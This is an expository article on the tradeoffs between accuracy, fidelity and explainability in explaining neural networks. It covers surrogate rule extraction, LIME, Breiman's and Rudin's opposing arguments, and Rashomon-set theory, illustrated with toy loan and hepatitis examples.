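# Fidelity versus explainability in explanations of neural networks

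## What accuracy, fidelity and explainability mean

The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to describe, in terms people can follow, how machine-learned models reach their outputs. Much of its work concerns neural networks, which compute with far more numbers than anyone can read through. A description short enough to read usually leaves out part of what the network computes. Engineers can instead restrict a network from the start so that people can read it, but this rules out some computations it might otherwise have learned. Researchers have argued over which loss to accept since the first attempts to turn small networks into if-then rules, in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

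### What a network is, and what it is to explain one

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, describes the standard design. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image or the answers on a form. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the following layer. The last layer gives the output. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the outputs with known right answers and adjusting all the weights a little to reduce the error.

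A toy network for loan applications illustrates this. Its three yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0, are a steady job, a missed payment and a guarantor. Unit A has weights of 4 on the job and −4 on the missed payment, and a constant of −2. An applicant with a job and no missed payment produces a sum of 2, which the usual S-shaped curve turns into an activation of 0.88. Every other applicant produces a sum of −2 or less and an activation of at most 0.12. Unit B has a weight of 4 on the guarantor and the same constant, so its activation is 0.88 with a guarantor and 0.12 without. The output unit multiplies both activations by 4, adds the results, subtracts 3 and applies the same curve. The network approves the loan if the result is above 0.5.

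Explaining this network means giving a person a usable account of how its inputs lead to its outputs. One such account is the rule "Approve anyone with a guarantor, and anyone with a steady job and no missed payment", which matches the network's decision for all eight possible applicants. Someone who reads or runs this rule in place of the network is using it as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. The rule still leaves out some information, because it treats all jobless applicants with a guarantor alike, while the network scores them 0.73 if they have a clean record and 0.63 if they have missed a payment. In a real network, with thousands or billions of units, few activations match a phrase so neatly, and an explanation leaves out much more.

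### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the truth. Fidelity is how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the network it explains. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the two side by side for a set of extracted rules, where R(x) is the rules' answer on a test case x, N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the right one:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

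The formulas differ only in what the rules have to match, but the two scores can still be different. Suppose a network sorts 100 cases into two classes and gets 90 right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 92. On the other 8 cases, exactly one of them is right each time, because there are only two classes. The surrogate's accuracy therefore depends on how many of those 8 cases the network got right.

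| Disagreements where the network is right | Disagreements where the network is wrong | Cases the surrogate gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 82 |
| 4 | 4 | 90 |
| 0 | 8 | 98 |

So a surrogate with 92 per cent fidelity can be much less accurate than the network or much more accurate. If the network's accuracy is *a* and the surrogate's fidelity is *f*, the surrogate's accuracy can lie anywhere from *a* + *f* − 1 to 1 − |*a* − *f*| (provided *a* + *f* is at least 1). If the network makes any errors, these two figures determine the surrogate's accuracy only when fidelity is 100 per cent. The surrogate then makes the same errors as the network and has the same accuracy.

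When the network makes a mistake, the surrogate can copy it and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It arises in practice, and several teams found that the rules they extracted from a network did better on new cases than the network did. Zhou argues that only accuracy matters if the surrogate will replace the network, and only fidelity matters if it will explain a network that stays in use. In the second case, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad result because it may hide the network's limitations, as Bewley (2020) points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. Like Zhou, Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between the two aims.

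A fidelity score also applies only to the cases used to measure it. Bewley describes an experiment in which decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests, learned to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9 per cent on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. This is probably partly because a copy's small deviations take the car into situations the original would never have met, where a high score on the original's own driving guarantees little.

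### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the network actually performs, and neither score shows whether it does. For example, a decision tree for the toy loan network could test for a guarantor first, then for a job, then for a missed payment. Its verdicts match the network's on all eight applicants, so its fidelity is perfect. But the tree isn't faithful, because the network computes two activations side by side and adds them rather than running tests in sequence. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same point about scientific models and the phenomena they predict: "agreement in behaviour fixes nothing about agreement in structure".

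The gap matters in practice once inputs change. If every applicant with a guarantor in the test data lives in one district, a surrogate that uses the district instead of the guarantor will have perfect fidelity on those data. It will fail on the first applicant from another district who has a guarantor. Such an applicant is out of distribution, meaning systematically different from the data used to fit the surrogate.

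Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some researchers treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. The paper defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour on a particular input, and proves that three standard measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures apply to explanations that highlight the words a prediction is based on. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted words remain, so a small drop counts as faithful. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, so a large drop counts as faithful.

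Sufficiency tests whether the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs them. The two measures can conflict. Suppose a model gives an invented film review, "superb film, never dull", a 0.95 probability of being positive. "Superb" alone also scores 0.95, and the review without it scores 0.80. "Never" alone scores 0.50, as does the review without it ("superb film, dull"). Highlighting "superb" does better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better, with a drop of 0 against 0.45. Highlighting "never" does better on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better, with a drop of 0.45 against 0.15. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice for the use at hand. That seems right, and it means that readers learn little from a claim that an explanation is "faithful" unless they know which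 test was used.

Readers cannot be relied on to notice an unfaithful explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) and from utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). Sun warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may still not match the model's decision process.

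### Explainability and how researchers measure it

Explainability is how easily a given person can follow an explanation. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that a model can be clear to its engineers and opaque to everyone else, and that seeing every part of a model does not amount to understanding it. For example, a decision tree with thousands of branches is fully visible but too large for anyone to take in. Small trees can also mislead people. In one study Sokol and Vogt cite, people shown a drawing of a tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, although it may not be.

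The easiest measure of explainability to compute is size. Researchers count the rules in a rule set and the conditions in each rule. For trees, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists depth, number of nodes and number of leaves. These counts are easy to reproduce, but they can disagree. One rule with twelve conditions has the same total number of conditions as six rules with two each, and it is unclear which is easier to follow. There is also no way to convert a count for one kind of model into a count for another, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), which counts non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, compares models only within a family.

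Evidence on whether smaller explanations are easier to use is mixed. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed their screening. Participants read sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody had prior knowledge. They then had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given one, or work out whether a changed input would alter the answer. Longer rule sets slowed people by around 10 seconds and newly defined concepts by around 20, while repeating the same terms made little difference. None of these variations significantly affected how often people were right, perhaps because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. The number of conditions can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Defining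 a concept once and reusing its name tends to shorten the rules that use it, yet people answered faster when the concept was spelled out inside each rule.

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed 390 people pairs of short and long rules and collected nearly 3,000 judgments of which rule was more plausible. They found no general preference for the shorter rule, and a weak preference for the longer one in two of four subject areas. This is compatible with the findings of Lage and colleagues, because finding a rule convincing is different from being able to use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a separate definition for the ability to use a model, under which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

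Other tests measure what an explanation helps people do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines an explanation's utility as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. It defines a corresponding measure for repairing the model's errors, and another for whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way. These measures are much closer to what explainability is supposed to mean than a count of rules is. They are also more expensive, and the results depend on who takes part and what task they are given.

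Perhaps for that reason, few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search, of which 128 (0.7 per cent) tested an explanation on people. Their keyword search must have missed some, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7 per cent. Many of the tests they found were weak. Some asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. So the field has no agreed measure of explainability. The size counts are convenient but do not reliably measure understanding, and the tests with people are scarce and measure different things.

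### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc method explains a network after it has been trained without regard to explanation. An explainable-by-design method constrains the network's architecture or training so that people can read its workings directly. The distinction is not always sharp. Sokol and Vogt note that an oversized decision tree, though transparent by design, may need a further step to extract a few readable rules from it. Terminology also varies. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for the readability of a model's structure and "explainability" for the match between a model and existing scientific knowledge.

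Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. The loan rule above is global. Telling one applicant "you were approved because you have a guarantor" is local. It can be true and useful without showing how the network treats applicants who have no guarantor.

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules or something similar. Researchers still use the classification of these methods that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), which sorts them by how much they use the network's internal structure.

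- Decompositional methods write rules for each unit and then join them up. In the loan network, unit A is on when there is a job and no missed payment, unit B is on when there is a guarantor, and the output is on when A or B is. Substituting the first two rules into the last gives the rule for the whole network.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to the pairs. Eight inputs cover the loan network completely, but thirty yes-or-no questions already allow more than a billion combinations, so in practice these methods usually work from a sample.
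- Eclectic methods mix the two, for instance by examining the units but writing rules that run straight from inputs to outputs.

The choice between pedagogical and decompositional rules affects what a good fidelity score can show. Pedagogical rules may match the network's outputs very well, but nothing in the procedure ties them to its internal steps. Decompositional rules refer to those steps but treat each activation as either on or off. This quantisation, which replaces a continuous value with one of a few discrete ones, discards information.

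### The tradeoff and three responses to it

In *ERIC*, which presents a mostly decompositional extraction method for image-recognition networks, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) write that the more explainable a method's output is, the lower its fidelity tends to be, because making continuous values discrete loses information. They add that there is no consensus on how to quantify explainability, so it can only be measured through proxies, while fidelity can be reported as a percentage.

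People often confuse this with a claim about accuracy, but the two need separate evidence. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the second as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. The loss Townsend and colleagues describe affects the explanation and leaves the network unchanged, whereas the loss in Crook and colleagues' version would affect the model itself, and so everyone who depends on its outputs.

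There are three main views on how to balance accuracy, fidelity and explainability. The first is to train the network freely and explain it afterwards, which preserves its accuracy but means accepting an imperfect explanation. The second is to build an explainable model from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this in high-stakes decisions, because post-hoc explanations are unreliable and explainable models can usually perform about as well. The third is to choose according to the task. On this view, explainability takes priority in a system that advises a doctor who must justify decisions to others, but can be given up for accuracy in a fully automated system with less at stake.

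## The case for training freely and explaining afterwards

One argument for explaining a network after training is that requiring it to be readable can make it fit the training data less well. Training searches the functions a network could compute for one that fits the data well. A readability constraint removes some of those functions, so the best one left can fit the training data no better than the best one overall. On new cases, a constraint sometimes helps because it can stop a network from fitting noise, so only experiments can show how much it reduces accuracy.

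Crook and colleagues expect that constraining neural networks to make them explainable will worsen their performance in some fields. They think neural networks find "hidden patterns", complex, non-linear combinations of inputs that help prediction and are hard to put into words. Researchers in image recognition and language processing spent years designing input features by hand, with poor results. Networks that learned their own features then did much better. Crook and colleagues infer that simpler models probably cannot learn the patterns these tasks require. Townsend and colleagues add that a constrained search may also produce less new knowledge.

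### Breiman's argument

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) is an influential statement of this position that predates modern deep learning. It describes two cultures among people who analyse data. Some assume an equation for how nature produces the data and estimate its coefficients. Others treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well, such as a neural network. Breiman, a statistician who had consulted for years, wanted far more of the profession to put prediction first.

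Breiman's main evidence compared single decision trees with random forests. A forest is a large set of trees, say 100, that are each grown with some randomness and vote on the answer. On all ten data sets the forest made fewer errors on new cases than the single tree, and on five it made at most half as many. For handwritten digits the error rate fell from 17.1 to 6.2 per cent, but for diabetes it fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman called this conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler is better, and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

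These figures show only that one readable kind of model was less accurate than one unreadable kind, not that every readable model would be. In a published reply to the paper, Bruce Hoadley described a scoring method from the company Fair, Isaac that was both accurate and interpretable, and Breiman dismissed it as an exception.

Breiman also argued that it is better to explain an accurate model, because an explanation of a poor model can be clear but wrong. His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables each, to predict who survived. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the variables through an S-shaped curve, was wrong for 17.4 per cent of patients, and the forest was wrong for 12.3 per cent. To explain the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients held back from training and recorded how much the errors increased. Variables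 12 and 17 mattered most, and a forest that used either one alone was wrong for only 14.3 per cent of patients.

The usual way of reading the regression, by the size of its coefficients, pointed to variables 7 and 11 instead. But a regression on those two alone was wrong for 22.9 per cent of patients, compared with 20.6 per cent for simply predicting that everyone survives.

The example also gives the other side some support. Once the forest had identified variable 12, a regression on that variable alone closed part of the gap between the full regression and the full forest. It was wrong for 15.7 per cent of patients, fewer than the full regression but about five patients more than the full forest.

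### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning (2016) had presented the plans to prospective applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with a chart comparing learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. The chart shows deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as less accurate but easier to explain.

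The chart was not based on data. Gunning's slides mark the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, use the same word for the whole graph. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that neither axis has units and that it is unclear what experiment could produce such a picture. The chart therefore illustrates the programme managers' belief that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable, but it is not evidence of a tradeoff.

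DARPA's programme aimed to produce techniques that were more explainable and still performed well, and it funded three approaches. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features, and some built models with a readable structure. Others worked on "model induction", which extends pedagogical rule extraction to any trained model and any readable approximation of it.

One later result from the programme does not fit the chart well, because explaining a trained network made the system more accurate. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from 2021, describes guided zoom, a technique built from algorithms first developed for explanation. It compares the parts of an image that led to a network's prediction with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can then correct the prediction. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of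 birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft.

### The LIME objective

Gunning and Aha's example of model induction is the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME explains one output at a time. It first rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then removes parts at random, records the network's score for each altered version, and fits a simple model to those scores. The explanation is the simple model that solves this problem:

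ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

- x is the input, f is the network, and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.
- G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small trees, and g is one member of it. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total in brackets smallest.
- πₓ gives each altered version z a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
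- L is the mismatch between g and the network near x. For each altered version, LIME squares the difference between the network's score and g's score and multiplies it by the weight. L is the sum of the results.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum.

The toy loan network illustrates how the penalty works. It gives a score of 0.98 to an applicant with a steady job, no missed payment and a guarantor. Changing some, all or none of these three facts gives eight versions of the applicant. Suppose that each changed fact halves a version's weight, and that g is a constant plus a weight for each fact it mentions. The best explanation of each length is then as follows.

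| Facts mentioned | Best explanation | Mismatch L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A constant score of 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Guarantor +0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Guarantor +0.45, steady job +0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Guarantor +0.45, steady job +0.28, no missed payment +0.28 | 0.04 |

If Ω adds 0.10 per fact, the one-fact explanation has the lowest total, 0.25. At 0.02 per fact, the best explanation includes all three facts, and at 0.20 it includes none. Raising the penalty therefore gives a shorter explanation with lower fidelity, and lowering it does the reverse. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero up to K words and to infinity beyond that. They kept this limit constant in their experiments, but suggest that it could be as large as the user can handle.

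Even with three facts, the explanation does not match the network perfectly, because in this network a steady job helps much more when there is no missed payment, and a weighted sum cannot express that. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a network is highly non-linear even close to the input, the chosen family of explanations may contain no faithful one. The explanation in the two-fact row is also not unique, because replacing "steady job" with "no missed payment" would leave exactly the same mismatch. Two applicants with identical records could therefore get different explanations, and nothing in the formula would favour either one.

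### Fitting the explanation to the audience

Because the explanation is separate from the network, one network can have several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues note that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while lay people may prefer a short list of weighted features. The explanation can also use different features from the network's own inputs. For example, a text classifier may work on long strings of numbers that stand for words, but LIME can still explain the classifier's predictions in terms of the words.

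Turek separates audiences by what they need to do. Developers want fine detail to debug the system, users want help with a decision, and regulators want to know whether the pattern of decisions meets the rules. About 12,700 people took part in the DARPA programme's user studies. Turek concludes that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can hinder people's performance, which is a reason to give a busy user less detail than a developer would want.

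### Approximation as modelling

Every explanation of this kind leaves something out, but defenders of these explanations can reply that scientific models do too, and are useful largely for that reason. Breiman points out that physicists accept the equations of general relativity, which are considerably harder to understand than Newton's, because they describe the world better. But Breiman grants that Newton's laws are good enough for designing structures. Engineers can use those laws safely because their error at everyday speeds is known and tiny.

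Crook and colleagues defend incomplete explanations in a similar way. They argue that an explanation is sufficient if the few features it mentions expose a fault, whereas a complete one might contain so much detail that people miss the fault. They also cite psychological research in which people preferred explanations that gave a limited set of relevant causes.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example, though their classifier was not a neural network. It sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94 per cent of held-out cases. LIME's explanation of a single prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation left out almost everything about the classifier, but it was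 enough to show that the accuracy score did not indicate how well the classifier would do on other messages.

The comparison with science only works if someone measures the explanation's error. Breiman once asked a computer scientist at a money management company how he explained stock-picking neural networks to clients. The computer scientist said he fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Breiman tells the story approvingly to show that interpretability is a secondary goal, but the story includes no check on whether the trees matched the networks. Without one, the clients could not know whether the trees accurately explained the networks.

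Measuring the error is easier here than in physics, because anyone with access to a network can run it on as many inputs as they like, while a physicist needs an experiment for each new case. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating how well g matches the network on the altered inputs and showing users the result. Researchers can also test the methods that produce explanations. Crook and colleagues describe a check on methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. Grad-CAM, which is widely used, passed the check, and guided backpropagation failed it.

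These measurements have limits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. One is that LIME alters the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. More basically, a fidelity score measures how often an explanation fails but not where. Engineers know that Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, but a user given a score of 92 per cent doesn't know which cases make up the other 8 per cent. This is part of why Rudin rejects approximate explanations for high-stakes decisions. A user can catch a wrong output by running both the network and the surrogate on the case at hand, but matching outputs don't show that the two reached them for the same reasons. The modelling defence is therefore much stronger when a surrogate is used to predict a network's outputs than when it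 is used to explain them.

### Networks already in use

There is also a practical argument for post-hoc explanations, which holds whether or not they are better. Developers train widely used large language models without any readability constraint, so anyone who has to explain one must start from an existing network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the review by Barez and colleagues, suggests that this won't change soon. Weight-sparse training, one alternative it covers, forces most of a network's weights to zero so that each unit depends on only a few others. This currently takes much more computing power than ordinary training, and it remains difficult to keep the result interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have billions. Another alternative, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces each weight with a curve that people can inspect, but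 nobody has convincingly demonstrated it at the scale of a large language model.

Barez and colleagues write that building for interpretability preserves more information about the original computation than post-hoc approximation does. Their review also includes a compromise, in which researchers train an existing language model a little further so that each step of its processing draws on fewer of the preceding words. The model performs nearly as well as before, and its internal workings become easier to trace.

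## The case for building the network to be explainable

In a network that is explainable by design, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the output. Rudin's example is a prototype network that identifies birds. During training, it picks out parts of the training images that are typical of a species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. The explanation is the list of prototypes and weighted similarities, so it matches the last step of the calculation exactly. The layers that measure similarity are as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary network.

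### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin's main argument against explaining an opaque model afterwards runs as follows.

1. If a surrogate gave the same output as the network on every input, people could use the surrogate and would not need the network.
2. A surrogate that is simpler than the network must therefore differ from it on some inputs.
3. Users do not know which inputs these are, so they cannot tell whether a given explanation is right.
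4. Users who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the network either.

Comparing the two outputs on the case at hand partly answers the third step, but Rudin also warns of surrogates that give the right output for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. A surrogate that used race could then match many of the scores while giving a false account of how COMPAS produced them. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

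### Equal outputs in a simpler form

The second step of the argument does not follow from the first, because two models can give the same outputs even if one is much simpler. For example, the rule for the toy loan network is far easier to read than the network's weights and constants.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a more general example. Suppose there are three lists of four conditions each, and a rule approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one list. The rule has 12 conditions. An equivalent version takes every possible trio made of one condition from each list, and requires applicants to meet at least one condition in each trio. This version has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requirements. If training had produced the long version, the short one would be a simpler surrogate with perfect fidelity.

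Rudin anticipates this reply in a brief aside, saying that the original model would then be interpretable. This assumes that interpretability depends on what a model computes, however it is written down. Dziugaite and colleagues instead allow one version of a model to be interpretable and another not to be. Their usage is closer to the ordinary idea of being able to read something, and under it Rudin's claim that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity is false. But the reply does little to justify keeping the network, because anyone with a readable surrogate that has perfect fidelity can use it instead, as Rudin recommends.

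The reply also does not show that a given network has such a surrogate. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a decision tree built from a fixed set of simple tests can imitate a classifier. They prove that only three outcomes are possible. A classifier that answers "yes" for points inside a circle can illustrate them.

- **No tree can get arbitrarily close to the classifier.** This happens if the tests can only ask how high up a point is, because the tree then cannot separate two points at the same height.
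- **Trees can get as close as desired, but no fixed limit on their depth works for every distribution of inputs.** This happens if the tests can use any straight line. The more the inputs crowd around the edge of the circle, the more lines the tree needs.
- **One fixed depth is enough for any desired fidelity and any distribution of inputs.** This happens if no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, because a polygon with a fixed number of sides can then separate the two classes.

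Whether a short and accurate surrogate exists depends on the classifier, the available tests and the inputs. Bressan and colleagues do not address how hard it is to find one.

Rudin's argument also does not apply to explanations that are not meant to reproduce the whole network. Sokol and Vogt point out that a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have altered the output, can be completely true to the model. For example, the loan network approves an applicant who has a guarantor but no job, and would refuse the same applicant without the guarantor. Anyone can confirm this by running the network, but the explanation covers only that one case. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to another and may depend on circumstances that are not in the data.

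### What restricting the models can cost

The objection that a readability constraint can only remove possible models has a simple mathematical form. Let H be the set of all models that training could produce, and let H_I be the readable ones among them. Let R(h) be the probability that a model h is wrong on a new case. Then:

min over h in H of R(h) ≤ min over h in H_I of R(h)

In words, the best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, however one defines "readable".

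However, training usually finds a model that does well on a limited sample of cases, partly by luck, rather than the best model in the set. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the additional error from choosing a model using a limited sample. Restricting the set can increase approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it often reduces estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. The following invented figures show how the balance can change with the amount of data.

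| Training cases | Full set: approximation + estimation error | Readable set: approximation + estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 4% + 7% = 11% | 6% + 2% = 8% |
| More | 4% + 3% = 7% | 6% + 1% = 7% |
| Very many | 4% + 0% = 4% | 6% + 0% = 6% |

The inequality holds in every row because 4 is less than 6, but the readable set gives the more accurate model when data are scarce.

A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, estimation error is at most a constant times √((V + log(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of training cases. V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of cases that the models in the set can sort into two classes in every possible way. A smaller V lowers the limit, but the benefit shrinks as m grows. With enough data, restricting the set to readable models can therefore no longer improve accuracy much, and it reduces accuracy if the best readable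 model is worse than the best model overall. This limit is for the worst case, and a particular training method may do much better.

The inequality also assumes that the data stay the same. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In such a project, a readable model can be more accurate because it helps people improve the data.

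### The Rashomon set

*Disciplining Deliberation*, a 2024 paper on tradeoffs in machine learning (*Disciplining Deliberation*), notes that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The more accurate models there are, the less likely this seems. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this idea precise. They define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

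Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the full set of models, L is the average loss on the training data, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong, θ = 0.01 admits every model within one percentage point of the best. Breiman took the name Rashomon from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

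Semenova, Rudin and Parr first assume that the simple models are a random sample of all the models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1 per cent of them are near-best on new cases. A random sample of 526 then gives at least a 99 per cent chance that the lowest training loss among the simple models is close to the best achievable loss on new cases. If only 0.1 per cent are near-best, the sample must contain 5,156 models to give the same assurance.

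Real simple models are not a random sample, so a second theorem drops this assumption. It assumes instead that every near-best complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ, and that the losses of any two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. Switching from a complex model to its simple neighbour then increases the loss by at most Kδ. If the complex model's loss is below the Rashomon limit by at least that much, the simple model is in the set too. A larger set can hold more such pairs, and so contains more simple models.

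### Why noise matters

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcomes a model has to predict. Two people with identical records may differ in whether they are arrested within two years, for instance because only one finds a job.

Suppose one model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and another on 14 per cent, and chance then flips a fifth of the outcomes. Their error rates become 26 and 28.4 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. The typical random variation in the first model's error rate on a sample of 100 cases grows from 3 points to 4.4. The better model becomes harder to identify, and performance on the training data becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new cases.

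Analysts who notice this usually switch to a simpler set of models, such as shallower decision trees. Semenova, Chen and colleagues find across 19 data sets that simpler sets of models have larger Rashomon ratios, and they prove this result for decision trees under certain assumptions. An analyst who has switched to a simpler set may therefore find an even simpler model that performs about as well. The paper supports these steps in particular settings but does not prove that they hold in general.

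Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this theory to argue that Breiman was wrong to see a general conflict between simplicity and accuracy. In Rudin's view, Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. It covered linear models, and trees from an algorithm called CART, which builds them by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. Rudin also counts generalised additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results. Such a model can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, which a straight line cannot. Modern algorithms can also search for a tree that minimises this total:

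share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the tree

With λ = 0.01, the tree grows by one leaf only if this reduces its error by at least one percentage point. The formula resembles LIME's, but it measures error against the right answers rather than against the network's answers, as LIME's does.

Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Image recognition has little noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks dominate it. Rudin also counts language as having little noise, which is debatable because many different words could follow "She opened the". Yet large networks predict the next word much better than simple models do. So noise does not seem to be enough by itself, and the other condition, that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, also matters. The theory therefore gives the least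 support to readable models in the areas where people rely most on neural networks.

### What the Rashomon argument leaves open

A large Rashomon set makes an accurate simple model more likely, but does not guarantee one. Nobody can measure the set of models that are near-best on new cases, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest testing indirectly, by running several very different algorithms on the data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a readable model is worth searching for. Even then, a readable model from the set could be less accurate than the best one by up to the tolerance θ.

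A mathematically simple model may still be hard to read. For example, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and rounding each of a model's scores to the middle of its band changes no score by more than 0.05. The rounded model has only ten possible outputs, but the boundaries between the inputs that produce them may be too intricate for anyone to follow.

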